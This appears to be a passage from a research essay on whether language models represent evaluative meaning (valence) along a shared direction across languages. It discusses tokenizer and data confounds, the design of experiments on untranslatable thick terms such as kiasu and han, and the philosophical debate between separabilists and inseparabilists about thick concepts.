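Averaging hidden states over a word's tokens can reverse the word's measured valence. For example, a gap word might have three tokens whose hidden states, after subtracting the language average, are (2, 0), (1, -3) and (-2, 3). The first number is valence, the second is description, and only the last token reflects the whole word. The average is about (0.33, 0), so a strongly negative word looks slightly positive and its description is lost. Using only the last token gives the right answer, provided the model has combined the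 tokens into a representation of the whole word by then.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reads the last token of a split word for this reason, citing earlier evidence that the whole word's meaning is found there. *LAMB* (2026), which introduces a language model for Latin, cites a comparison that gives this choice some support. Accuracy was 80.2% with the last token, 79.4% with the first and 77.6% with the average of the tokens. However, the task was to identify grammatical features, which Latin mostly marks at the end of a word, so the last token had an advantage that it may not have for valence.

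*What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026), a study of Amharic and Hausa, explains when averaging should beat reading the first token. If each token gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the word's meaning, averaging cancels noise and helps more as the number of tokens grows, but if the first token already represents the word, averaging makes the estimate worse. According to the study, the choice should matter little in pretrained encoders because every token's state can draw on the whole sentence, but this reasoning doesn't apply to models that read from left to right.

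The last token needs checking too. In Korean, the dictionary forms *taptaphada* and *uulhada* both end in *-hada*, so the last token of either word may be a piece that thousands of other words share. Its hidden state can still carry the meaning of the earlier tokens, but a researcher should confirm this on ordinary Korean adjectives first.

Sentence-level readings include the surrounding words. In "She is X", a one-token adjective makes up a third of the average over all tokens, while a three-token adjective makes up three fifths, so token count changes the adjective's weight. The last token of the sentence may be a full stop. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averages worked better than last tokens for vectors representing a whole language, and attributed this partly to punctuation and position. Averaging over sentences could thus work well for estimating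 the language average m_L, even if the last token of the word is better for measuring its valence.

A probe should be fitted and tested on hidden states read in the same way, either at the last token or averaged over a word's tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that hidden states at intermediate tokens have their own mean and spread, so a direction estimated from them would differ from one estimated at the last token. The study therefore re-estimates the direction for averaged readings. Without this step, a probe fitted on one-token English words could fail on averages over three-token Hokkien words even if the two languages shared a valence direction at the last token.

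### Changing only the tokenizer

Comparing existing languages can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because languages differ in many other ways. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with about 1 billion parameters each, changing the tokenizer while keeping the model design and source of text the same. They trained some models on one language and others on equal amounts of English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had about 64,000 tokens, but they built the tokenizers from text in 419, 20, five or two languages, and a tokenizer that covers fewer languages can give each one more of its vocabulary.

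Alignment here is how often a sentence's hidden state was closer to its own translation's than to any other translation's, counted in both directions. Tokenizers for fewer languages generally gave much higher alignment in layers 0 to 8 of 16. From layer 9 onward, alignment was high with both the 419-language and the five-language tokenizers. For English and German, it first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the other three tokenizers.

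A poor tokenizer vocabulary can therefore make two languages look different in an early layer even if their representations converge later. A researcher who measured valence only at layer 6 might mistake this difference for evidence of separate valence directions. Repeating the measurement at later layers would help rule out this error, at least for ordinary words. The study compared whole sentences, so it doesn't show whether the representations of rare words converge by the same layer.

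Better tokenizers also fit more text into the same number of tokens, which improves the model overall. When von Rad and colleagues controlled statistically for model quality, about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained. But more vocabulary didn't always improve alignment. Alignment between English and Chinese fell when the tokenizer went from five languages to two, possibly because a fairly small set of characters covers most written Chinese.

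Higher alignment did not make training on one language help more with another. The researchers measured this transfer by comparing a bilingual model's prediction error in one language with the error of a model trained only on that language, after both had seen the same number of tokens in it. With every tokenizer, adding English helped French most, made little difference to German and slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese. No tokenizer moved the average by more than half a percentage point.

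The study didn't test whether a valence probe works in a second language, which is a different kind of transfer. Even so, its result is a reason not to treat similar hidden states as a sign that knowledge passes from one language to another. The study used small models, one training run per setup, and only languages with plenty of text. Every bilingual pair included English, so the study provides no evidence about pairs such as Arabic and Chinese.

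### One direction in 31 languages

Training data can affect directions as well as individual words. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, estimated a direction separately in each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The direction is the difference between the model's average hidden state when it answers questions as an assistant and its average when it plays characters such as a shaman or a prisoner. This isn't a valence direction, but valence directions estimated with the same difference-of-means method could differ across languages in a similar way.

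Cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. To estimate how much text is available in each language, the researchers used its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Similarity tended to rise with that share (rank correlation 0.774). It averaged 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of pages, 0.777 for those with 0.1% to 1%, and 0.577 for those with less. This pattern suggests that Swahili scored low because the model has read much less of it. Researchers who got the same numbers in a study of valence might mistake this effect for a difference in how Swahili and English speakers praise and condemn.

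Noise explains very little of the Swahili result. Two independent runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so the correction used earlier for valence directions gives:

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.378 / 0.927 ≈ 0.41

That is still far below 1, but the correction covers only variation between runs. A mistranslated prompt that affected both Swahili runs in the same way would lower the cosine with English without lowering the agreement between the runs. A language model translated all the prompts, and no native speakers checked them.

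Yoo and colleagues also considered fertility, because they averaged hidden states over all the tokens in each answer. They measured it in tokens per character instead of per word, because four of the languages, including Chinese and Thai, don't put spaces between words. Fertility had a rank correlation of -0.875 with the cosine, stronger than the correlation for web share. Both remained significant in a joint regression, with standardized coefficients of 0.485 for web share and -0.429 for fertility. At equal fertility, then, a web share one standard deviation higher went with a cosine about half a standard deviation higher.

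Vocabulary similarity to English doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because it no longer predicted the cosine once the regression included web share. The correlation between the cosine and web share also appeared in two other models, although it was much weaker in Llama 3.3 70B (0.48) than in Gemma 2 27B (0.83).

Chinese doesn't fit the pattern. It has one of the largest web shares, but its cosine with English was only 0.621, the lowest of any language with more than 1% of pages. Its average cosine with the other non-English languages was 0.509, while those languages averaged 0.785 with each other. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so the model's training data probably has a larger share of Chinese than the web does. A lack of data is therefore unlikely to explain the low cosines, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant persona may have a component that the English one lacks.

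The length of the direction shows how far apart the two averages are, and it generally increased with web share. Chinese had the longest direction, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English. In a valence study, a low cosine with a short direction would suggest that the model hardly separates praise from blame in that language. If the direction were long, a low cosine would be better evidence for hypothesis 3, that the languages have different valence directions.

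Li, Zhao and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern for sentiment in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024). They fitted probes to hotel reviews in 16 languages, machine-translated from English. In the small model Qwen-1.8B, the German and French probe weights had a similarity to the English weights above 0.6 across most layers, while those for languages such as Tamil and Oriya typically stayed below 0.3. In a second task in the same model, judging whether statements about cities were true, the Tamil and Oriya probes did no better than guessing. The weights of a probe that can't do its task are mostly noise, so their low similarity to English weights doesn't show that the languages use different directions.

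### When shared valence is English valence

The opposite error occurs if the model converts text in other languages into something close to English before evaluating it. Schut and colleagues looked for signs of this with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state to see what word it would produce. They had each model write 720 sentences, then checked whether an English equivalent of each word had appeared at an intermediate layer. When the models wrote in Mandarin, they found an English equivalent for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Gemma was trained mainly on English, while Aya was trained for 23 languages. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the" and "of".

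The researchers then tried to make the models write about a given topic by adding a vector to the hidden states. The vector for "love", for example, was the difference between hidden states for love and for hate. Vectors made from English text generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Yet vectors for the same topic had cosines of about 0.8 across languages. Valence directions from English and another language could therefore have a high cosine even if the model relies mainly on the English one.

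It is unclear how far this applies to reading a single word. Dumas and colleagues moved concepts between translation prompts and concluded that models have representations that aren't tied to any one language. Schut and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right, because a model might encode a concept in a shared form but use a more English form when it writes. The tasks also differed, since Dumas and colleagues asked for a single translated word and Schut and colleagues asked for open-ended sentences.

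If the model relies on English, hypothesis 1 may still be true of the model, in the sense that one probe works for both languages. But the probe would be detecting the valence of the English equivalents, so the result would be weak evidence of how speakers of the other language evaluate things.

Native speakers' ratings can reveal this. Suppose an English probe's predictions for Spanish words correlate at 0.70 with Spanish speakers' ratings and at 0.78 with English speakers' ratings of the translations, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.90. Controlling for the English ratings, the partial correlation between the predictions and the Spanish ratings is about 0. The probe would seem to work in Spanish only because Spanish and English speakers mostly agree. For *kiasu*, a researcher could check whether the predicted valence is closer to Singaporeans' rating of *kiasu* or to English speakers'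 rating of "greedy".

Labels taken from English speakers can't support a comparison of how well a model represents valence in different languages. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, probed Llama-3.3-70B for the valence of words under English, Dutch and Chinese prompts. They took all the positive and negative labels from English speakers' ratings. The probe's accuracy exceeded 99% in the deeper layers for English. It reached about 90% for Chinese and 74% for Dutch, and the Dutch figure fell to 59% at the last layer. Yuan and colleagues conclude that Chinese prompts produce stronger and more stable representations of valence than Dutch ones.

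The prompts don't support that conclusion. They imitated people judging words from an unfamiliar language, so the Dutch prompts contained romanized Chinese words and the Chinese prompts contained Dutch words. The higher score was therefore for Dutch words in Chinese sentences. Some of those words, such as *restaurant* and *intellect*, look exactly like their English equivalents, while Chinese romanized without tone marks is often ambiguous (the word for "worm", for instance, appears as *qu*). The difference in scores may mostly reflect how easily the model could recognize the words. Also, because the probe was a small neural network, even a high score wouldn't show that valence lies along one direction.

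Shared spelling between languages can create false agreement or hide real agreement. The hidden state for Dutch *restaurant* may come from the English word, while Dutch *made* ("maggot") looks like an English verb with no clear valence. Schut and colleagues found that 14 of the Dutch words on their list had the same spelling as an English one. A test of gap words should leave out such words or analyze them separately.

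### Translated text and famous gap words

Translations in the training data can also make a model treat two words as more similar than speakers do. A translator working from an English story about a thief's shame might write *nanakedu*, although Malayalam speakers rarely use it for theft. A model that reads many such translations could learn to apply *nanakedu* wherever English writers use "shame". It would then use the two words similarly partly because English writers had chosen the situations in which *nanakedu* appeared.

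Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, investigated this kind of influence in XLM-R. They took 271 emotion words and, for each one, correlated its distances from other emotion words in English with the same distances in another language. They did this both in XLM-R and in separate models for each language. The average correlations with English were:

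| Language | Separate models | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training anchors emotion words to English. But the separate models also differed in their training data, while XLM-R's included sources such as Wikipedia, which has articles on the same topics in many languages. Each separate model's own errors would also lower the correlations in the first column. The researchers machine-translated the English phrases, so if XLM-R had learned the same conventional pairings from translated text, the correlations in the second column would be higher. More recent comparisons of separately trained models have found considerably more agreement, though they compared sentences and used a different measure.

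A model may know famous gap words mainly from English explanations. If it places *han* close to "resentment" for that reason, the result will look like evidence for hypothesis 2, although the model has only repeated an English writer's gloss.

Choosing obscure gap words instead brings back the rarity problem. A better list would include words that are about equally common in native text but differ in how often English texts explain them. If only the frequently explained words match the English valence direction, the explanations probably caused the match.

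### Controls and what they leave unresolved

The simplest control is to compare gap words with translatable words of the same frequency and token count. Controlling for token count can change results considerably. *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology* (2025) measured how much a word's pitch reveals about its identity. It repeated its analysis using only words with few tokens, and the estimates rose for most languages. But strict matching might leave almost nothing to analyze in a study with as few gap words as the existing Korean–English one. Common, single-token gap words are also more likely to be the famous ones. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate word frequencies from other text.

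Another way to control for token count is to split ordinary words artificially. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) does this with words that Llama 2 7B normally handles as one token. It splits "table" into "ta" and "ble", for example, and compares the hidden state at the last piece with the one for the whole word. A researcher could split "greedy" into as many tokens as *kiasu* and measure how far its valence and anchor profile shift. If the split alone shifted them as far as "greedy" is from *kiasu*, that distance would be poor evidence of a difference in meaning. But the model seldom processes "greedy" in pieces, so an artificial split may distort its representation more than a normal split would. The method also keeps the word's frequency the same, so it can't test the effect of rarity.

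Regression can use the whole list instead of discarding unmatched words. For each word, the researcher takes the size of the error in its predicted valence and fits:

error = b₀ + b₁ log(frequency) + b₂ (tokens) + b₃ (gap)

Here "gap" is 1 for gap words and 0 for translatable ones, so b₃ is the additional error for a gap word compared with a translatable word of the same frequency and token count. The same equation works with the mismatch between anchor profiles in place of the valence error.

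Rare words usually have more tokens, which makes the effects of frequency and token count hard to separate. If the two have a correlation of 0.8, the standard errors of b₁ and b₂ are about 1.7 times what they would be if the two were uncorrelated, and at 0.9 they are about 2.3 times as large. The estimate of b₃ also becomes less precise if nearly all the gap words are rare. In comparisons between languages, a shortage of training text is one cause of high fertility, so holding fertility constant, as Yoo and colleagues did, removes part of the effect of the data along with the effect of the tokenizer. Web share is also only a rough measure of a model's training data, so some of the effect of that data may show up as an effect of fertility.

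Balanced bilingual models reduce the dominance of English, but researchers have to decide what to balance. With equal numbers of tokens, a language whose words split into more tokens gets less text. In the study by von Rad and colleagues, the same number of tokens covered 20% to 48% more text with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one, depending on the language. Equal numbers of bytes don't mean equal content either, because Arabic takes about 1.6 times as many bytes as English to say the same thing. Even a perfectly balanced model may have learned from translated pages or from English explanations of gap words.

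If the anchor profiles of *han* and "resentment" match in separately trained Korean and English models, English-centered processing inside a model can't explain the match, but translated text in the Korean training data could. Using separate models to test whether two languages share a valence direction also requires a rotation learned from translation pairs, and a mismatch is hard to interpret if one model is worse than the other.

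Controlled pretraining is the most direct way to test causes. Researchers could train two Korean–English models on the same text, but remove English passages that explain *han* from one model's data. If an English probe gives *han* the same valence in both models, those passages weren't needed for that result. Changing only the tokenizer, or only the proportion of Korean text, would test the effect of each in the same way. Each setup needs several training runs, since two models can differ by chance even with identical data.

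Such experiments require so much computing time that they are practical mainly with small models. The 39 models in the tokenizer study took 4,330 hours of processing on one kind of chip and 2,930 on another, with a single run per setup. Small models may never learn a rare gap word well enough to pass the screen. A larger model might learn the word from native text and depend less on English explanations, or it might retain those explanations better.

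## What each combination of results would show about thick terms

No single measurement can establish hypothesis 1, that a gap word shares its valence direction with words in another language but matches none of them in description. A valence probe that works on *kiasu* would fit both hypothesis 1 and hypothesis 2, that the model gives *kiasu* the content of a familiar word such as "greedy". A study therefore has to take all the measurements on the same words, in the same model and at the same layer. Jung and colleagues' similarity scores, Sikora and colleagues' valence directions and Kollareth and colleagues' comparison of extensions can't be combined this way because each study used different words.

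### What each hypothesis predicts

In the table, similarity and extension overlap compare a gap word with its nearest equivalent, with ordinary translation pairs as the baseline. The last row lists the hypotheses each measure can distinguish.

| Hypothesis | Valence transfer | Direction agreement | Similarity after valence is removed | Cross-language erasure | Extension overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
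| 1. Shared valence, different description | As good for gap words as for translatable words | Near the noise ceiling | Lower than for translation pairs | Removes almost as much valence as same-language erasure | Low |
| 2. Shared valence and description | As good for gap words as for translatable words | Near the noise ceiling | About the same as for translation pairs | Removes almost as much valence as same-language erasure | High for real near-equivalents, low if the model has flattened the gap word |
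| 3. Different valence directions | Poor for all words in the other language | Well below the noise ceiling | No prediction | Removes little valence | No prediction |
| 4. Valence and description interact | Poor for new subjects, even within one language | Depends on the subjects in the word lists | No clear prediction | Leaves valence that probes refitted within one subject can read | No prediction |
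| Tells apart | 1 and 2 from 3; also 4 from the others, if the test holds out whole subjects | 1 and 2 from 3 | 1 from 2 | 1 and 2 from 3; also 4 from the others, if probes are refitted by subject | Real near-equivalents from 1 and from flattened words |

Three of the measures distinguish hypothesis 3 from hypotheses 1 and 2, but only similarity after valence is removed distinguishes 1 from 2 inside the model. If ordinary translation pairs also match poorly on that measure, the study can't distinguish 1 from 2, however well the valence probe works.

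Hypothesis 3 makes no prediction in two columns because it concerns only the valence direction. Two languages could have different valence directions and also lack matching descriptions for their gap words, so a study should report the two findings separately.

If the first measures show that valence is shared, the profiles and the speakers' judgments together give four possible outcomes:

| | Speakers apply the words to different cases | Speakers apply the words to mostly the same cases |
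|---|---|---|
| Profiles match worse than translation pairs | Hypothesis 1 | The model has probably learned the gap word badly |
| Profiles match as well as translation pairs | The model has flattened the gap word into a familiar one | The words are near-equivalents |

### Thresholds and sample size

Researchers can explain away almost any mixed result after the fact, and experiments on thick terms have already faced this problem. Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, a symposium with a commentary by Cepollaro, reports that the evaluation in a thick term is harder to take back than an ordinary suggestion but easier than a strict implication. Cepollaro points out that both sides can explain this result. Those who think the evaluation is part of the word's meaning can say that people made sense of the sentence by reading the word non-literally. Their opponents can say that people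 use the word to evaluate so often that the association is hard to set aside.

The remedy is to fix the thresholds before collecting data. The threshold for cross-language erasure could be a percentage of the same-language effect. In the earlier Spanish example, erasing the English direction lowered the probe's correlation with ratings by 0.41, which is 87% of the 0.47 drop from erasing a Spanish direction. In the version of the example that favored hypothesis 3, the figure would be 9%. A study might count results above 75% as support for a shared direction, those below 25% as support for hypothesis 3, and those in between as undecided.

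Concluding that valence transfers to gap words requires a margin for how much worse the probe may do on them than on translatable words. Suppose researchers pair each of 25 gap words with a translatable word of the same frequency and token count, and compare the errors in predicted valence on a scale from -3 to +3. They treat an average difference smaller than 0.3 as negligible, so they require the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between -0.3 and +0.3. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, their average has a standard error of 0.8/√25 = 0.16, and the interval extends about 0.27 to either side. Even if the probe did equally well on both kinds of word, the interval would lie within the margin in fewer than one study in five with 25 pairs, compared with about 96% of studies with 100 pairs.

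More sentences per word won't make up for having too few words. If the researchers recorded hidden states for each of the 25 gap words in 40 sentences, they would have 1,000 hidden states but still only 25 words. Suppose the prediction error varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 between words and another 0.8 between sentences for the same word. The standard error of the average is then √(0.64/25 + 0.64/1,000), or about 0.16. Treating the 1,000 hidden states as independent would give 0.04, which makes the result look about four times as precise as it is. The analysis should therefore treat the word as the unit, and any resampling should keep each word's sentences together.

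Finding 100 suitable gap words is hard. EVOKE's 1,427 Korean emotion words yielded only 19 for Jung and colleagues' study. At that rate, finding 100 would require a list of about 7,500. A study could look beyond emotion words, as a test of thick terms should anyway, or combine several language pairs. But 100 gap words from five language pairs would still provide only five cases for judging whether the result holds across pairs.

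Support for hypothesis 1 also requires that several predictions all pass. If three predictions each have an independent 80% chance of passing when the hypothesis is true, all three will pass only 51% of the time. One failed prediction is therefore weak evidence against hypothesis 1 unless the measurement that tested it was precise.

### What philosophers disagree about

If a large study clearly favored hypothesis 1, whether that showed the separabilists to be right would depend on what the two sides believe about extension. The separabilist conclusion would be that a thick term combines an evaluation, which languages share, with a description, which they may not.

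The simplest separabilist view comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that a thick term has a descriptive meaning with an evaluation attached. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that we can mute the evaluation in a word such as "chaste" with scare quotes or a certain tone of voice, leaving a descriptive concept that applies to exactly the same people. Simon Blackburn goes further, as Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick*. He holds that there are no thick concepts, only loaded terms whose evaluation is not part of the concept they express.

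Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concept", and John McDowell deny that the description alone could determine where a thick term applies. McDowell argues that an outsider to a close-knit moral community could never learn where its word for a virtue applies without trying to understand what its members admire. The outsider doesn't have to share the community's values, but Williams thought that even an anthropologist has to imagine holding them.

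Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, defend separabilism while accepting that evaluation helps determine a term's extension. In one of the two ways they suggest this could happen, the description only narrows the range of cases. Calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good because of some property it has as a distribution, without saying which property. One person may think the property is equality, and another may think it is reward according to merit. These two people disagree about which distributions are just, but they are using the same concept.

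In the other, the description itself contains an evaluation. Elstein and Hurka analyze a courageous act as, roughly, a good act in which someone accepts harm or the risk of it for the sake of goods greater than the harm. The Spartans' stand at Thermopylae was courageous because Greek civilization was worth defending, but someone who risks death to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy. So applying the word requires judging which goals are worth the risk. We can make that judgment without the concept of courage, so the parts of the meaning remain distinct.

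Pekka Väyrynen rejects the assumption, shared by many people on both sides, that overall praise or blame is part of a thick term's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with people who object to the sexual morality behind "chaste". They avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" The last two don't say that Isolde is chaste, so they shouldn't commit the speaker to praise if the praise is part of what the word literally expresses. Väyrynen concludes that the praise is normally in the background, where listeners take it for granted because most people who use the word share it.

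Defenders of the usual view have replies, such as Brent Kyle's suggestion that objectors avoid saying "Isolde isn't chaste" because it hints that she is unchaste. The cancellability experiments don't settle the dispute, because they tested only direct denials of the evaluation, while Väyrynen's argument relies on indirect ones, such as saying that Isolde is chaste, whether or not that is a good thing.

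### The argument from shapelessness

Many philosophers have used McDowell's outsider to argue for inseparabilism. For "cruel", the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose some purely descriptive account picked out exactly the acts that are cruel.
2. An outsider could then learn that account and predict how people would use "cruel" in new cases, without any idea why they condemn cruelty.
3. No outsider could do this.
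4. So no such account exists. Cruel acts have nothing in common that we can state without evaluative terms, which is what philosophers mean by calling the extension of "cruel" shapeless.
5. Therefore the evaluation and the description in "cruel" are not separate components.

The support for step 3 comes mostly from examples. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes Little's example that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. Kirchin's example shows how easily a new detail can change the verdict. It may be cruel to refuse a child chocolate, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth, and kinder still to share it if someone has just hurt her feelings.

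Hare rejected step 3. He thought an outsider could observe similarities between the old cases and a new one, and infer from them whether the word applied. McDowell's followers answer that the relevant similarities are evaluative, but that is the point in dispute, and a few well-chosen examples can't settle it.

Elstein and Hurka reject step 5. On their account, an outsider who knew only the descriptive part of "courageous" would fail to predict its use because he wouldn't know which goals were worth the risk, but the word's meaning would still have distinct parts. Roberts agrees that the argument fails against separabilism in general, although her aim is to clarify the inseparabilist view. She argues that inseparabilists need shapelessness to distinguish their position from separabilist alternatives. They must also hold that a thick concept is evaluative in itself, not because it is linked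 to a thin concept such as "bad".

Väyrynen questions whether the argument has anything to do with evaluation. It may be impossible to say what all painful things have in common without using the word "painful", and philosophers have had trouble defining even "horse" or "red" in other terms. If many ordinary descriptive words are this hard to define, the difficulty of defining "cruel" doesn't show that evaluation is responsible.

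He also points out that a word's extension can change with context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee have no age in common, so someone who ignored the context could never work out what "old" applies to. But once the context sets a standard, all the old things in it exceed a certain age. "Selfish" may work similarly. Keeping something for oneself may count as selfish when others would gain more from it by some margin that depends on the context. If so, the outsider in step 3 might fail only because he doesn't know the threshold.

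### What a shared valence direction would and wouldn't show

Any list of numbers can be split into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, so the fact that a hidden state splits into a valence part and a remainder is no evidence for separabilism. Finding the same valence part across many words, subjects and languages would be stronger evidence, because a random direction wouldn't be shared in this way. But that finding would concern how the model stores what it learned from text, and text contains associations as well as meanings. If people who write "chaste" mostly approve of chastity, the model will learn to place the word on the positive side even if Väyrynen is right that the praise is no part of its meaning. "Sunny" also gets its positive valence from association.

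Inseparabilists can also accept a common valence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of Harcourt and Thomas on which "brutal" relates to "bad" as "red" relates to "colored". All red things are colored, but no further ingredient added to "colored" gives "red". Similarly, on this view, all brutal acts are bad, but no further ingredient added to "bad" gives "brutal". Someone who holds this view should expect "brutal", "cruel" and their counterparts in other languages to have something negative in common. They deny only that the rest of such a word's meaning is a description which, with or without a separate evaluation, settles where the word applies.

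Failing to find a separate valence direction would support hypothesis 4, but not necessarily inseparabilism. A model could combine a distinct evaluation and description by multiplying them, or in some more complicated way that a linear probe would miss. Similarly, a rectangle's area can't be expressed as a sum of its length and width, even though length and width are distinct.

Elstein and Hurka's separabilism even gives a reason to expect such an interaction. On their account of justice, someone who comes to value merit over equality changes which distributions he calls just. A model that had learned this might not represent "just" as the sum of an evaluation and a description, even though the word's meaning has those two parts. The word list could also be at fault, as in the earlier example where erasing valence removed 64% of the variance in harmfulness.

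### Predicting where speakers will use the word

A more informative experiment would test step 3 directly, by checking whether knowing the evaluations helps predict where speakers will use a word once the descriptive features are known. Researchers would write perhaps 200 scenarios and ask native speakers whether the word applies to each. A second group, who never see the word, would rate descriptive features such as how much harm the act did, what the person intended and how much they gave up. A third group would rate how good or bad the act was. One statistical model would then predict the use of the word from the descriptive ratings alone, and another from both sets of ratings. Researchers should compare the models on scenarios that neither was fitted to, and preferably on whole kinds of scenario left out of the fitting, since McDowell's claim is about applying the word to new cases.

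The scenarios have to include cases where description and evaluation don't match. Elstein and Hurka discuss two such cases for "cruel", taken from Hilary Putnam. Surgeons before anesthesia caused terrible pain but weren't normally cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person astray to keep them from fulfilling a talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. A description of the surgeons' motives is enough to explain the first case, but the second seems to require a judgment that losing the chance to develop a talent is a serious evil. If every scenario involved obvious and deliberate pain, the ratings of badness would add no information beyond the description.

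Adding ratings of badness can improve predictions of a word's use even when speakers apply the word without evaluating anything. Suppose speakers apply "cruel" purely according to how much harm an act does, and that the ratings of harm and of badness each equal the true harm plus independent noise with the same variance as the true harm. The harm ratings alone would then explain 1/2 of the variation in the word's use, and both sets together would explain 2/3. The improvement would come only from the extra information about harm in the badness ratings. A second set of harm ratings from new people would also raise the figure to 2/3, so badness ratings have to improve the predictions by more than that to show that evaluation matters.

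It could also stand in for a descriptive feature that nobody thought to rate. Comparing speakers who read the same scenario reduces this problem. In one of Elstein and Hurka's examples, a person chooses 10 units of happiness for himself over 11 for someone else. A strict impartialist calls this selfish, while someone who thinks people may favor themselves a little does not. Both know the same facts, so an unrated feature of the scenario can't explain their disagreement. The researchers should ask speakers about their general moral views weeks before they judge the scenarios, since people who have just called an act selfish may adjust their principles to match.

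For *kiasu*, the study could compare Singaporeans who admire the attitude with those who dislike it. Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* makes a similar comparison with Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic* who despises justice but still argues with its defenders about what is just. If both groups of Singaporeans apply *kiasu* to the same incidents, overall approval or disapproval doesn't determine which incidents the word fits, but a narrower evaluation still might. Perhaps waiting in line for hours is *kiasu* only when the prize isn't worth the wait, so the word fits waiting for a free toy but not for scarce medicine. The study should therefore collect separate ratings of how good the act was and how much its goal was worth.

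Väyrynen also warns that people may withhold a word they consider true because saying it would mislead. Someone who objects to the values behind "chaste" may refuse to call Isolde chaste but admit under pressure that the word is true of her. Participants should therefore say both whether they would use the word and whether it would be true. What counts as generous differs for a millionaire and a pauper, so each scenario also has to supply the context that sets the standard.

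Researchers could also run this test with a language model's hidden states for the scenarios in place of the descriptive ratings. They would erase information about the badness ratings from the hidden states and test how well what remains predicts speakers' use of the word. They could then add back each scenario's position along a valence direction estimated only from English words. If this improved predictions of where Singaporeans apply *kiasu* by more than a random direction did, the shared direction would carry information about which situations the word applies to, as well as about its tone. A loss of accuracy after the erasure would be harder to interpret, because the erasure may also have removed descriptive information.

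If descriptive features predicted a word's use almost up to the noise ceiling, that would count against shapelessness for that word. It wouldn't prove Hare right about meaning, because a descriptive formula could match the use of "cruel" without giving its meaning. "Water" and "H2O" apply to the same things, for example, but someone can understand "water" without knowing any chemistry. If evaluations clearly improved the predictions, that would count strongly against Hare's view, but Elstein, Hurka and McDowell would all have expected it.

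One further comparison could help decide between them. Elstein and Hurka consider the reply that only someone who already understands integrity can tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters for integrity. They find this implausible, because someone could then know that a goal is good in the ways that matter for courage and for benevolence without knowing whether it is good in the way that matters for integrity. To test this, researchers could ask people how much various goals are worth, without mentioning any virtue, and use that single set of ratings to predict where speakers apply "courageous", "benevolent" and "showing integrity". If those ratings worked for all three, the evaluation inside these words would look like a common component, as Elstein and Hurka claim. If each word needed its own ratings, from people who already understood that word, the inseparabilists would have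 the better explanation.
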